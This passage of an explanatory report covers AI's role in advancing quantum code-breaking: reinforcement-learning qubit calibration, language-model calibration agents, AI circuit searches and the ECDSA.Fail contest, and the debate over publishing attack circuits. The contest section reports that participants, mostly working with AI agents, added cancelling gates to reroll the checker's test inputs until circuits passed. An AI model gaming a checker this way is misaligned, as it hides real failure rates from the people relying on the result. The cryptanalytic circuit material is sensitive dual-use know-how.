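The agent minimizes the rate of detection events, C, because logical errors are too rare to learn from quickly, and because nobody knows the correct logical value in the middle of a real computation. The two are closely related. For small changes in the settings,

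$$\frac{\Delta\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{d+1}{2}\,\frac{\Delta C}{C}$$

so at distance 7, a 5% fall in detection events should bring a fall of about 20% in logical errors. In principle an agent could also lower C by making the checks worse at noticing errors. The team measured logical errors separately to rule this out, and they fell as expected.

Google's engineers first calibrated the chip as well as they could, using automated routines and days of expert work. Reinforcement learning then cut logical errors by about another 20%, in five runs each on distance-5 surface and color codes. This corresponds to about 7% fewer physical errors, according to the formula for the suppression factor Λ. On a chip like Willow, with a Λ of 2.14, that would reduce the number of physical qubits needed to reach a given logical error rate by roughly 15%, slightly more than the 12% estimated for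 a neural decoder. In a separate Google experiment, which prepared the special states that Toffoli gates use up, the same fine-tuning cut the states' error rate about tenfold.

The team also reported record error rates per round of 0.077% for a distance-7 surface code and 0.82% for a distance-5 color code. The surface-code rate was 0.143% a year earlier, but reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. With the same matching decoder on both datasets, the rate fell from 0.227% to 0.142%. A 20% reduction from reinforcement learning would account for about half of that drop, and the rest presumably came from the hardware and the expert calibration. Replacing the matching decoder with AlphaQubit 2 then lowered the rate to 0.077%.

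### How well it follows drift

To test the agent against drift, the team shifted several settings on a distance-5 patch while the code ran. Some shifts were sudden, some rose and fell smoothly, and others switched on and off. Compared with leaving the settings fixed, steering reduced the average logical error rate by 24% and made it 2.4 times as stable, measured by how widely it varied. Also adjusting the decoder to match the changing noise improved these figures to 31% and 3.5 times. The team made the decoder adjustments afterwards from saved data, using a method that would be hard to run during a computation.

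After a sudden shift, the agent took about 130 epochs to recover. An epoch currently takes one to ten minutes, mostly for reasons unrelated to the qubits, so recovery took between about two hours and a day. The rounds of checks take only about four seconds per epoch, so recovery would take around nine minutes if the control system could keep up. That would be useful in a 12-hour attack on RSA, but in a 23-minute attack on an elliptic-curve key, the agent would have time to correct only the slowest drift.

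Recovery would be slower on a machine that uses atoms as qubits. With a round of checks every millisecond and the same number of rounds per epoch, an epoch would last over an hour and recovery would take about six days. Slower rounds give the decoder more time to work, but they also reduce how much data the learning agent gets in a given time.

Steering during a live computation would also cause errors, because the agent learns by trying settings that are mostly a little worse than its best guess. In the team's simulation of a distance-3 patch with 41 settings, steering still did better than fixed settings, provided that the drift took more than about 150 epochs to complete a cycle. Faster changes need a fix in the hardware. The researchers' example is high-energy particles striking the chip, whose effects usually fade long before the agent could respond.

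They also simulated patches up to distance 15, with nearly 39,000 settings, and found that the number of epochs needed didn't grow with the size of the patch. This is probably the most important result for a large machine, but the simulation assumed that each operation's error rate depends only on its own settings, which leaves out cross-talk between qubits. *Optimal Calibration of Qubit Detuning and Crosstalk* (Shnaiderov, Ben Dov and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-talk as a key challenge in calibration. The method did work on the real chip, which had cross-talk, though only up to distance 7.

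The agent can also start from bad settings. When the team scrambled the settings until the logical result was no better than chance, the agent recovered the performance of the expert calibration in about 1,000 epochs. But a new chip has never had working settings, and a person or another program has to find the first ones.

### Language models that read the plots

Finding those first settings takes a lot of judgment, because a plot may show a clear dip at the qubit's frequency, only noise, or a dip caused by something else. Ordinary scripts handle unexpected results badly, so several groups have used language models to run the process. An early system, described in *Automating Experiments with Knowledge-Based AI Agents*, calibrated both one-qubit and two-qubit operations on a superconducting chip.

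Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an NVIDIA-led group, tested plot reading separately in *QCalEval*. They collected 243 cases, most of them simulated, from 22 kinds of experiment and asked 18 models six questions about each, ranging from describing the plot to deciding what to do next. The models were good at describing plots but much worse at diagnosing what had happened, unless the prompt included labelled plots from earlier experiments.

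| Model | Diagnosis score without example plots | With example plots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 81.4 |
| NVIDIA Ising Calibration 1 | 75.3 | 42.4 |

Ising Calibration 1 is an open model that NVIDIA trained specifically for this work. It had the best average score when given no examples (74.7 across all six questions), but it did much worse when given several plots to compare, as did the model it was built from. The tests date from April 2026, and the leading labs have released several stronger models since.

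In 85% of wrong diagnoses, the model classified a failed experiment as successful. This is the more harmful mistake because it passes a wrong value on to every later calibration step, while a false alarm only requires repeating one measurement. If each qubit required ten plots and a model read each plot correctly 90% of the time, only about a third of qubits would be calibrated without a misreading.

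Xu and colleagues, a group in Beijing, guarded against this by limiting which results their agent may accept. Experts first supervised a language model on a single qubit, then on a 16-qubit chip. The model then wrote up what worked as a set of procedures. Each procedure has numerical tests that a result must pass before the agent can save it, and instructions for going back a step when a result fails. The agent that runs these procedures is a fairly small open model, fine-tuned on records of earlier calibrations.

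On a 112-qubit chip, the agent finished in 4.7 hours and obtained a valid measurement of energy loss for 108 qubits. The team estimates that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours. In a comparison on 16 of the qubits, the agent took 0.6 hours and the expert 3.8, and their results agreed on 14. The agent saved time mostly by working without pauses and diagnosing problems quickly. The team describes the run as free of human intervention, although the 4.7 hours include some time spent reconnecting cables by hand.

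The agent's calibration was not as good as the expert's. Qubits across the chip kept their phase for a median of 7.9 microseconds at the agent's settings and 14.4 at the expert's. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the expert tuning each qubit to the frequency where magnetic noise affects it least, while the agent only came close. But finding that frequency is part of calibration, and a computation run at the agent's settings would suffer more phase flips. The agent also did not calibrate two-qubit operations, which are usually harder.

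At MIT, Yankelevich and colleagues gave a general-purpose agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a chip with six unconnected qubits that nobody had measured before. On the four fixed-frequency qubits, the researchers had to step in to improve only four of 40 measurements. The agent had more trouble with a tunable qubit, whose signal was faint over much of its range. It stopped too early, then accepted an incomplete scan, and reached a satisfactory result only after several hints. Once it had a good starting point, it supervised 200 measurements overnight.

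These agents were usually slower than an experienced researcher, who needs about a day for a set of fixed-frequency qubits and a week for tunable ones. The sixfold speedup in Beijing was on a different task, in which the agent followed procedures refined on a similar chip, while the MIT agent had to work out much more for itself. Even so, the MIT group now uses agents routinely because they can work at night.

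Yankelevich and colleagues think agents may need special training to develop an experimenter's intuition. Published papers are poor training material for this because they mostly report the final, successful measurements. Simulated chips could provide examples of failed ones. The agent in *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment* (2026) practises on a simulated chip, using the same kinds of measurement that real control electronics provide.

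### Keeping lasers on target

For atom-based machines, which need calibrated lasers, an agent has produced a tool that may be ready for use sooner. QuEra builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, using lasers that must stay within about a kilohertz of the right frequency. A vibration or a blocked beam can shift a laser to a wrong frequency, where it remains stable and appears correct. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company let Claude experiment on a test laser through an Anthropic interface that enforces safety limits on the equipment.

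Claude wrote a program that identifies the disturbance, restores the laser, and checks the result against an independent reference. It succeeded in 695 of 700 trials and correctly reported failure in the other five. Recovery took between 1 and 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. The finished program contains no AI, so engineers can inspect it and predict what it will do. That avoids the problem of false success, at least once people have checked the program. The company says its laser specialist stopped Claude more than once from pursuing plausible but wrong ideas.

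QuEra then had Claude tune the twelve settings that determine how steady the laser is. After some 12,500 trials, the laser's noise was five times lower. Measurements with an independent instrument showed that the result was as good as a specialist's tuning across most of the range and much better near 220 kHz, where the specialist had missed a resonance. Before tuning, the laser lost its frequency 1.6 times an hour, which would mean about 10,000 interruptions in a 264-day attack. Afterwards it didn't lose it once in 19 hours, though that is too short a test to rule out a failure every six hours or so. All of this took place on a test bench, not on a working quantum computer.

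### What better settings cannot fix

Xu and colleagues call calibration a critical barrier to building larger machines. They are probably right about labour, since no company could employ enough experts to tune a million qubits by hand. Agents solve only part of the problem, because at the Beijing agent's pace of about 2.5 minutes per qubit, calibrating 900,000 qubits one after another would still take more than four years. Finishing in 4.7 hours would mean calibrating some 8,000 groups of 112 qubits at the same time, each group with its own electronics.

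So the limit moves from people to equipment. Yankelevich and colleagues found that the measurements limit how fast the work can go, and that adding more agents doesn't help, because each measurement has to wait for the one before. They can measure several chips in one refrigerator, but only as many as the cables and control ports allow. In the 112-qubit chip, each qubit has one line for microwave pulses and another for tuning its frequency. A 900,000-qubit machine wired the same way would need 1.8 million lines, not counting those for readout and for the couplers between qubits. The lines also carry heat into a refrigerator that has to stay within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero.

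Google's results also suggest a limit to how much tuning can improve the qubits. After experts had tuned the chip, a search through more than a thousand settings lowered physical errors by only about 7%. The search may have missed a better combination far from where it started, but most of the remaining errors probably come from the qubits themselves, not their settings. Software can move a qubit's frequency away from a defect if another frequency is free, but removing the defect takes better materials and cleaner manufacturing.

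The boundary between settings and hardware is less clear for atoms. Physicists at the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) set a record for the accuracy of laser-driven operations on single atoms. The errors in these operations closely matched a model of the laser's noise, which suggests that steadier lasers would bring further gains. Some of that steadiness can come from better tuning, as at QuEra, and some needs a better laser. Larger machines also need more laser power, because light holds each atom in place. The atoms also have to stay usable for the whole computation. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the Caltech system with 6,100 atoms could run for less than 13 seconds, while the fastest atom-based attack in the previous section takes about ten days.

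## AI search for cheaper attack circuits

A shorter attack is easier to run on imperfect hardware because the quantum computer has to stay stable for less time. The attack's length depends largely on its circuit, the sequence of operations on the logical qubits. Researchers can improve the circuit without a laboratory.

In the attack on elliptic-curve keys, nearly all the work is one operation, point addition, which the circuit repeats 28 times. Shor's algorithm has to compute uG + vP, where G is the standard starting point, P is the public key, and u and v are 256-bit numbers in superposition. The usual circuit splits u and v into 32 blocks of 16 bits. For each block, an ordinary computer prepares a table of 65,536 points in advance, and the quantum circuit looks up the point it needs and adds it to a running total. The first lookup can go straight into the total, and extra processing after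 the run replaces the last three additions, which leaves 28. Babbush and colleagues therefore give the number of Toffoli gates in the whole attack as

$$T_{\rm attack} = 28\,\left(T_{\rm add} + 3\times 2^{16}\right)$$

Here T_add is the number of gates in one point addition, and the second term covers three table lookups. At 2.1 million gates per addition, the attack needs about 64 million. Removing 100,000 gates from each addition would remove 2.8 million from the attack.

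### Why division is the expensive part

To add a point A to the running total R, the circuit first finds the slope λ of the line through the two points:

$$\lambda = \frac{y_R-y_A}{x_R-x_A}$$

Squaring λ and subtracting both x-coordinates gives the x-coordinate of the sum. The y-coordinate takes one more multiplication by λ and a few subtractions. All of this arithmetic is modulo a 256-bit prime p, so each result is reduced to its remainder after division by p. Dividing by a number then means multiplying by its inverse. Modulo 13, for example, the inverse of 5 is 8, because 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13.

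An ordinary computer finds inverses quickly with Euclid's algorithm, which shrinks a pair of numbers step by step until it reaches 1. The number of steps and the choice at each step depend on the input. In the attack, the input is a superposition of a vast number of values, so the circuit can't stop early or skip a branch. It has to run a fixed number of steps, enough for almost every input, and include the gates for every possible choice.

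The circuit also can't overwrite a number it has finished with, because quantum operations other than measurement have to be reversible. It can't leave the number in place either, because the number would stay entangled with the result and spoil the cancellation that Shor's algorithm relies on. So it has to run much of the calculation backwards to clear its scratch space. This roughly doubles the number of gates, although a technique that uses measurements can clear some of the space with fewer gates.

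Because of these two problems, inversion uses more qubits and gates than any other step. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of logical qubits needed for the attack from 2,124 to 1,333, mainly by storing the numbers in Euclid's algorithm more compactly. Some of these numbers grow as others shrink, so they can share qubits.

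### Circuit simplification as a game

One way to use AI here is to train a neural network to simplify circuits. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaTensor-Quantum, a system from Google DeepMind and the quantum computing company Quantinuum that reduces the number of T gates in a circuit. T gates are resource-intensive, and a machine can build Toffoli gates from them.

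For a circuit on N qubits, the method represents each T gate as a list u of N zeros and ones. Multiplying the entries of u together in threes fills an N × N × N cube, and adding up the cubes of all R gates gives the circuit's signature tensor:

$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)}\otimes u^{(r)}\otimes u^{(r)} \pmod 2$$

Two circuits with the same signature tensor do the same thing, apart from gates that need few resources. So any smaller set of lists that adds up to the same cube gives a circuit with fewer T gates. The simplest saving, far easier to spot than most, comes from two T gates with the same list. Their cubes cancel because 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, and in the circuit the two gates combine into one gate that needs few resources.

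AlphaTensor-Quantum looks for them by playing a game. It starts with the cube, and each move subtracts the cube of one list and loses one point. The game ends when only zeros remain, and the number of moves is the number of T gates in the new circuit. The network learns from many games which moves lead to short games. Seven moves that together make up a Toffoli gate carry a penalty of two points instead of seven, because a good factory can supply a Toffoli gate with about the same resources as two T gates.

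On circuits of up to about 60 qubits, which the system could handle whole, it matched or beat every earlier method. It also found a way to multiply in number systems called binary fields that is as efficient as Karatsuba's method, a classic shortcut for ordinary computers. Bitcoin's curve, however, uses arithmetic modulo a prime. On arithmetic from Shor's algorithm, the system only matched the best human designs, but Ruiz and colleagues estimate that it saved hundreds of hours of research.

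In *Reusability Report*, Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) tried to reproduce AlphaTensor-Quantum's results with the code that Google DeepMind released. On three small circuits, they matched the published T-gate counts without the Toffoli discount. With the discount, they matched only one. For the other two they got 12 T gates where the original had 4, and a larger search brought these down to 8 and 10. They had far less computing power than the original team, which had used more than 3,600 of Google's TPU chips. In their tests, training time grew exponentially with the number of qubits, and they concluded that the method is probably worth the computation only for building blocks that many programs share. Point addition is such a building block, but it uses more than 1,000 qubits, and the largest case AlphaTensor-Quantum handled had 72.

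### Evolving programs that write circuits

A language model can avoid this limit by working on a program that generates the circuit, since a short program can describe millions of gates. The best-known tool for this is AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind. It works much like OpenEvolve, which was used for the 10,000-atom attack design.

*Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes* (2025) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to write Python functions that generate circuits for simulating molecules. The final program had about 1,300 lines and was hard to understand, so they had a language model summarize it and then checked the summary against the code by hand.

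Such searches seem to benefit a lot from better models. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports a search that used several language models of different strengths to look for circuits that operate on error-corrected qubits. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, was far more likely than the others to set a new record. Earlier searches of this kind relied on many cheap calls to weak models.

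Testing can still slow the search down. *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026) points out that each new version of the program has to run on several circuits before the search can continue, and that the model can learn little from a final score about why a change helped. The system it describes therefore also gives the model information about the test circuits and what happened during each run.

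None of these searches was aimed at breaking encryption. The first large AI search for a cheaper attack circuit followed an announcement by Google.

### Google's withheld circuit

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues reported two new point-addition circuits. One needs 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. In the attack designs based on them, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates is about ten times smaller than in the best earlier design. Google had always published such circuits in full, but this time the team kept them secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

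The team wrote a public program that simulates a point-addition circuit on 9,024 test inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. A proof tool then ran this program on the secret circuit and produced a short certificate that the run had taken place and every test had passed. An ordinary computer can do the simulation because the circuit does ordinary arithmetic on any single input, and the input is a superposition only in the attack itself.

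The program derives the test inputs from the circuit's description, so the team couldn't simply choose easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Rarer errors are acceptable because Shor's algorithm still works when a small part of the superposition is wrong.

The certificate could be forged because of bugs in Google's checking program, not a weakness in the mathematics behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used those bugs to get a proof accepted for a much better circuit that it did not have. Google fixed the bugs, and its own results were unaffected.

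Google's circuits had been secret for about two months when, on 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published a complete design and its code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The design needs about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's.

### An open contest

By then Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, had launched ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to shrink the same circuit. Anyone could download the leading circuit, improve it and submit the result. If a submission passed the automatic checker and beat the record, its source code became public. Long and colleagues report that more than 100 people took part in the first eight weeks, most of them with AI agents, and that the leaderboard accepted more than 400 submissions.

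The checker uses Google's method of deriving 9,024 test inputs from the submitted circuit. For each input it checks that the sum is right, that every scratch qubit is back at zero, and that no unwanted sign changes remain. The last two checks are necessary because a circuit can give the right sum and still ruin the interference in Shor's algorithm. The score is

$$S = Q \times T$$

where Q is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment and T is the average number of Toffoli gates the circuit carries out. Lower is better.

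The starting circuit scored 2,715 × 3,960,753, or about 10.75 billion. By 26 July, the record was 1,151 × 1,299,453, or about 1.496 billion. A later submission lowered it to 1,321 × 952,707, or about 1.259 billion, and was the first circuit reported with fewer than a million Toffoli gates.

### Dividing by keeping a record

The leading circuits perform division in two stages. Euclid's algorithm normally updates two pairs of numbers at the same time, one that shrinks towards 1 and one that builds up the inverse. A Google paper from 2025 showed how to save qubits by handling the pairs one after the other. The circuit shrinks the first pair and records which operation it used at each step, then repeats those operations on the second pair. Schrottenloher applied this idea to point addition.

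The record of 1.259 billion uses a variant that its designers call ping-pong. The circuit keeps two odd numbers and updates them in turn. If both leave the same remainder when divided by 4, the circuit replaces the number being updated with half their sum. Otherwise, it subtracts the other number from the one being updated and halves the result. The new number is always odd. The following table shows how this method finds the inverse of 5 modulo 13.

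| Round | Update | First pair | Second pair (modulo 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 13, 5 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | right number, add | 13, 9 | 0, 7 |
| 2 | left number, add | 11, 9 | 10, 7 |
| 3 | right number, subtract | 11, −1 | 10, 5 |
| 4 | left number, add | 5, −1 | 1, 5 |
| 5 | right number, subtract | 5, −3 | 1, 2 |
| 6 | left number, add | 1, −3 | 8, 2 |
| 7 | right number, add | 1, −1 | 8, 5 |

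In the last column, halving an odd number means adding 13 first, so half of 7 is 10. The method works because 13 is the same as 0 modulo 13, so the first pair starts as 0 and 5, which is five times the second pair. Both pairs go through the same updates, so the first is always five times the second modulo 13. When the first pair reaches 1 and −1, the second must therefore be the inverse of 5 and its negative. These are 8 and −8, and −8 is the same as 5 modulo 13.

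If the second pair starts as 0 and y, it ends with y divided by 5, so the circuit can compute the slope λ without a separate multiplication. The circuit records one bit per round, for "add" or "subtract", which is enough to reverse every update and clear the scratch space afterwards.

At full size, the ping-pong method takes 704 rounds and needs a qubit for each recorded bit. The previous leading design recorded its choices in 609 qubits, but in each step it had to compare two long numbers and swap them if they were in the wrong order. The ping-pong method looks at only the last two bits of each number and never swaps. It uses 171 more qubits and 26% fewer Toffoli gates than the circuit it started from.

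### Comparing the circuits fairly

On 26 July the contest's score was just under half that of Google's lower-gate circuit, which scores 2.993 billion (1,425 × 2.1 million). But the contest's task is easier, because the checker supplies the point A as ordinary, classical data, and participants used this to save gates. In the efficient version of Shor's algorithm, the circuit uses a block of u or v to look up A in a table, so A is in superposition as well.

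Long and colleagues therefore adapted the July circuit to take its points from a table. The adapted circuit needs 1,162 logical qubits and 1,684,161 Toffoli gates. It succeeded on 99.809% of 100,000 random inputs, and its score, allowing for retries, is about 1.961 billion.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per addition | Score | Includes table lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, starting circuit | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion | no |
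| Google, lower-gate version (Babbush and colleagues) | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.993 billion | no |
| Schrottenloher, lower-gate version | 1,462 | 2.06 million | 3.01 billion | yes |
| Contest, 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.496 billion | no |
| Contest, adapted for Shor's algorithm | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.961 billion | yes |
| Contest, ping-pong | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.259 billion | no |

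Google's circuit is built for use with a table, but its published figures leave out the lookups. Using Google's own formulas, the lookups add 16 qubits and 196,608 gates, which raises the circuit's score to 3.31 billion. The adapted contest circuit is about 41% better than Google's and 35% better than Schrottenloher's. These are large improvements for eight weeks, but much smaller than the 86.1% reduction from the contest's starting circuit, which was much worse than the best designs.

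Using the adapted circuit 28 times would take 47 million Toffoli gates, compared with 64 million for Google's. At the 15 microseconds per gate that Google allows, the attack would last about 12 minutes instead of Google's estimated 18. With an error rate of 0.19% per addition, the attack would fail about one time in twenty. Nobody has yet assembled and tested the complete circuit, or adapted the ping-pong version in the same way.

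### What the agents did and what people did

Participants mostly used general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with no special training for the task. In a typical setup, several agents each worked on one idea in a separate copy of the code. Other agents, sometimes running on a different company's model, then tried to reproduce any improvement. Participants also logged which ideas failed and why, so that later agents wouldn't repeat them but could return to one if the circuit changed.

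Most of the accepted changes were small. Long and colleagues classified 400 of them by main purpose and found that 244 removed unnecessary work, usually by shortening a calculation to the bits that affected the result. Another 50 made better use of scratch qubits. Only two replaced one algorithm with another, but such rare structural changes account for many of the largest drops in the score.

The most important structural change came from people. Schrottenloher published a design that applied the record-and-replay method to point addition before agents had done so, although the Google paper that introduced the method was already public. Participants and their agents then quickly built his design into the contest's circuit, and the number of qubits fell from about 2,000 to 1,168. The agents' failure to make the connection first is weak evidence that they couldn't have made it, because the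 contest had been running for only a few days and few people had joined.

The ping-pong method is the best evidence that agents can contribute structural ideas too. It combines the record-and-replay method with an older way of finding two numbers' common divisors from their last bits. Long and colleagues say it came from a workflow in which agents did much of the work, but they don't claim that an agent invented it alone.

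People usually chose the goals and noticed when progress had stalled. Sometimes they told agents to rebuild a whole component even though the score would get worse for a while. An agent rewarded only for immediate improvements would be unlikely to do this.

The contest can't show how much AI sped up the work, because participants chose their own tools, nobody ran a comparison group without agents, and the public record leaves out most failed attempts. At least one participant tried training a smaller model on examples of efficient, correct pieces of circuit, but its performance levelled off. Long and colleagues suggest that being able to run the checker and try again may matter more for this task than specialized training.

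### Passing the test

Designing circuits for point addition suits AI agents because good circuits are hard to find but easy to check. An agent can try hundreds of doubtful ideas, and the wrong ones waste only computing time. Agents that calibrate qubits don't have a check that is both easy and reliable.

The search also found weaknesses in the test. The checker derives its inputs from the circuit's description, so adding a few gates that cancel each other out changes the inputs without changing what the circuit does. Participants could repeat this until their circuit made no mistakes on the inputs it was given. The July circuit fails on 0.192% of random inputs, so it would pass 9,024 fresh tests only about once in 34 million tries. Of the 400 changes that Long and colleagues classified, 19 were made only to get luckier inputs. The tests on 100,000 independent inputs therefore measure a circuit's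 reliability better than its leaderboard rank does.

The score also leaves out much of what determines the time and hardware an attack needs. Two circuits with the same Q and T get the same score even if one can run many gates at once and the other has to run them in sequence. The score leaves out gates that are easy to perform, but adapting the July circuit for table lookups made its full list of operations 23 times as long. It also doesn't include the physical qubits needed for error correction, or the work of bringing distant qubits together. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (2025) deals with the problem of distant qubits on a flat grid.

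Multiplying Q by T also gives equal credit for halving the qubits and halving the gates, though a builder short of qubits might care more about the qubits. A separate track of the contest produced a circuit with only 825 logical qubits, and later one with 813. The 825-qubit circuit needs 489 million Toffoli gates per addition, which at Google's rate would stretch the attack to more than two days. As with the 1,100-qubit design, the larger patches needed for such a long run could cancel out the saving in qubits.

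### Whether to publish attack circuits

Google's team withheld its circuits because it thought detailed designs might help attackers. It still reported what computing resources they need, because people who overestimate how hard an attack is may put off replacing their cryptography. Security researchers often give a company a few months to fix a flaw before they reveal it, and longer if the fix is difficult. Babbush and colleagues argue that replacing elliptic-curve cryptography is an extreme case of a difficult fix. They used the proof because unsupported claims could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* invited others to help agree on rules for such disclosures.

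Gidney (2026), who co-wrote the paper, has since changed his mind. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, he says that he found the main improvement a year earlier and planned to publish it as usual, until others questioned whether that was wise. The proof was a compromise, and he never expected the secret to last the year. Attack circuits use the same adders and multipliers as other quantum programs, and his team had already published the key technique in a paper on a different algorithm, where Schrottenloher found it.

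Gidney gives three reasons why secrecy would fail even without such a clue. Announcing a secret result attracts many more people to the problem; ECDSA.Fail, for example, was a response to Google's paper. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. And if a code-breaking machine already existed, criminals or governments would learn from a proof whom to coerce. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

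Secrecy also hinders research. Luo and colleagues could not properly compare their circuit with Google's because they couldn't see how Google's worked. But in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a discussion on a mailing list about the US post-quantum standards, one participant found Google's figures unsurprising and thought it had probably used optimizations similar to published ones.

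The contest's organizers chose to publish everything. Long and colleagues say open results help people judge the risk and move to post-quantum cryptography in time. They also point out that a point-addition circuit is not a working attack, since it leaves out error correction and the rest of Shor's algorithm.

The case for publishing seems stronger for now. Only someone with a code-breaking quantum computer could use the circuit, while defenders can use the cost estimates today. Secrecy would protect slow-moving companies only if it lasted the years they need to replace their hardware, and Google's secret lasted two months. But Google's circuit is a weak test of secrecy in general, because its main idea had already been published. An idea with no published precursors might stay hidden longer, although agents that can search the literature and test thousands of variations will probably shorten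 that time. Gidney and Tanuj Khattar, who also co-wrote Google's paper, later reviewed drafts of the contest's paper, which links to the source code of its circuits.

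## How far AI could bring forward a code-breaking quantum computer

A code-breaking machine becomes possible once engineers can build and run together as many qubits as an attack needs. AI has so far done more to reduce the number needed than to increase the number engineers can build, because designing an attack that needs fewer qubits takes only computers, while building a bigger machine takes chips, lasers and refrigerators. How much time AI saves depends on whether the attack's qubit requirement or the hardware is delaying the machine.

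### The falling requirement

Most published estimates are for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key. Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2019 that this would take 20 million noisy qubits, and Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million in 2025, with the same assumptions about the hardware. That is a twentyfold fall in six years, so the estimate halved about every 1.4 years. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives the 2010 estimate as around a billion qubits, which means it halved about every 1.5 years between 2010 and 2025.

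Human researchers reduced the estimate from 20 million qubits to one million, and Gidney credits three published ideas. The first, from Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, replaces arithmetic on one 2,048-bit number with arithmetic modulo thousands of small primes, so that no working register has to hold the whole number. The second stores idle logical qubits more densely, and the third prepares the special states for Toffoli gates in less space. The new arithmetic originally needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, and Gidney had to cut that more than a hundredfold to make it useful.

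Gidney also wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Within a year, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) changed one of them by letting qubits connect over longer distances. This allows the design, from the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, to use qLDPC codes instead of the surface code. It needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits for an attack lasting about a month. This reduction also seems to be the work of people rather than AI, since it builds on existing codes and an existing method of computing with them. Because the design needs more capable hardware, the reduction doesn't simply continue the 1.4-year trend. The low qubit count also depends on fast qubits. With atoms as qubits and a round of error checks every millisecond, finishing in a month would take 9.5 million qubits at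 the same error rate.

The next estimate, from Cain and colleagues, fits the RSA attack on 13,255 atoms, using memory codes they found with the help of a language model. But Gidney's 6.5 billion Toffoli gates would take about 50 years at a quarter of a second each, the speed of the Cain group's balanced elliptic-curve design. Their faster version needs about 102,000 atoms and 97 days.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) gave an estimate of about 23,000 qubits. A cat qubit is a superconducting device designed to make bit flips extremely rare, which leaves mainly phase flips for the code to correct. The estimate assumes that bit flips never happen, but real hardware can only approach that.

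| Year | Estimate for 2,048-bit RSA | Physical qubits | Running time | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | – |
| 2025 | Gidney | under 1 million | under a week | arithmetic, storage, smaller factories |
| 2026 | Webster and colleagues | under 100,000 | about a month | qLDPC codes |
| 2026 | Cain and colleagues | about 102,000 atoms | 97 days | qLDPC codes on slower hardware |
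| 2026 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | about 23,000 cat qubits | 3.14 days | no bit flips |

### What AI search took off the RSA attack

The clearest AI-driven reduction in the resources needed came in November 2026, when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to redesign Gidney's whole circuit. Gidney's circuit works through about 20,000 small primes one at a time and does a separate table lookup for each, always using the same few bits of the exponent as the address. A lookup takes the same number of Toffoli gates however long its output is, so a single lookup can return the entries for many primes. The new circuits share each lookup among up to 24 primes. One of them needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates, compared with Gidney's 6.5 billion. Its number of logical qubits multiplied by its number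 of gates is 70% below the lowest that Gidney's design can reach.

Sharma and Lau (2026) had the same central idea at about the same time, and their paper, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, does not present it as an AI discovery. They share each lookup among up to eight primes and use 46% fewer gates than the best version of Gidney's circuit with the same number of qubits. So people would probably have found much of the saving without AI, though perhaps later or in a weaker form.

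Almost none of the saving is in qubits. The circuit with 0.98 billion gates needs 2,433 logical qubits, about 1,000 more than Gidney's. Even if all the extra qubits could be kept in his dense storage, at 430 physical qubits each, the machine would need about 430,000 more physical qubits, an increase of nearly half. Li and colleagues' smallest circuit needs 1,306 logical qubits, compared with 1,323 for the smallest version of Gidney's. The ECDSA.Fail contest similarly reduced the number of logical qubits by only about 2% from the smaller of Google's two circuits, once both include table lookups.

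Fewer gates make the attack shorter, which matters most on slow hardware. With the contest's circuit, the balanced atom design would break an elliptic-curve key in about 138 days instead of 264, if each gate took as long as before. But a saving on one machine may not transfer to another. Sharma and Lau found that widely sharing lookups helps on the surface code but slows down a compact neutral-atom processor.

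The number of qubits can't keep halving for long either. An attack on an elliptic-curve key needs about 1,200 logical qubits, and the smallest atom design already uses fewer than 10,000 atoms. Even if each logical qubit needed only one atom, there would be room for only three more halvings, unless the circuit can be made to use fewer logical qubits. Cain and colleagues expect better error-correcting codes to provide at most one of those halvings. Further software progress will have to come mainly from shorter attacks and from designs that tolerate worse hardware.

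### What the hardware can do now

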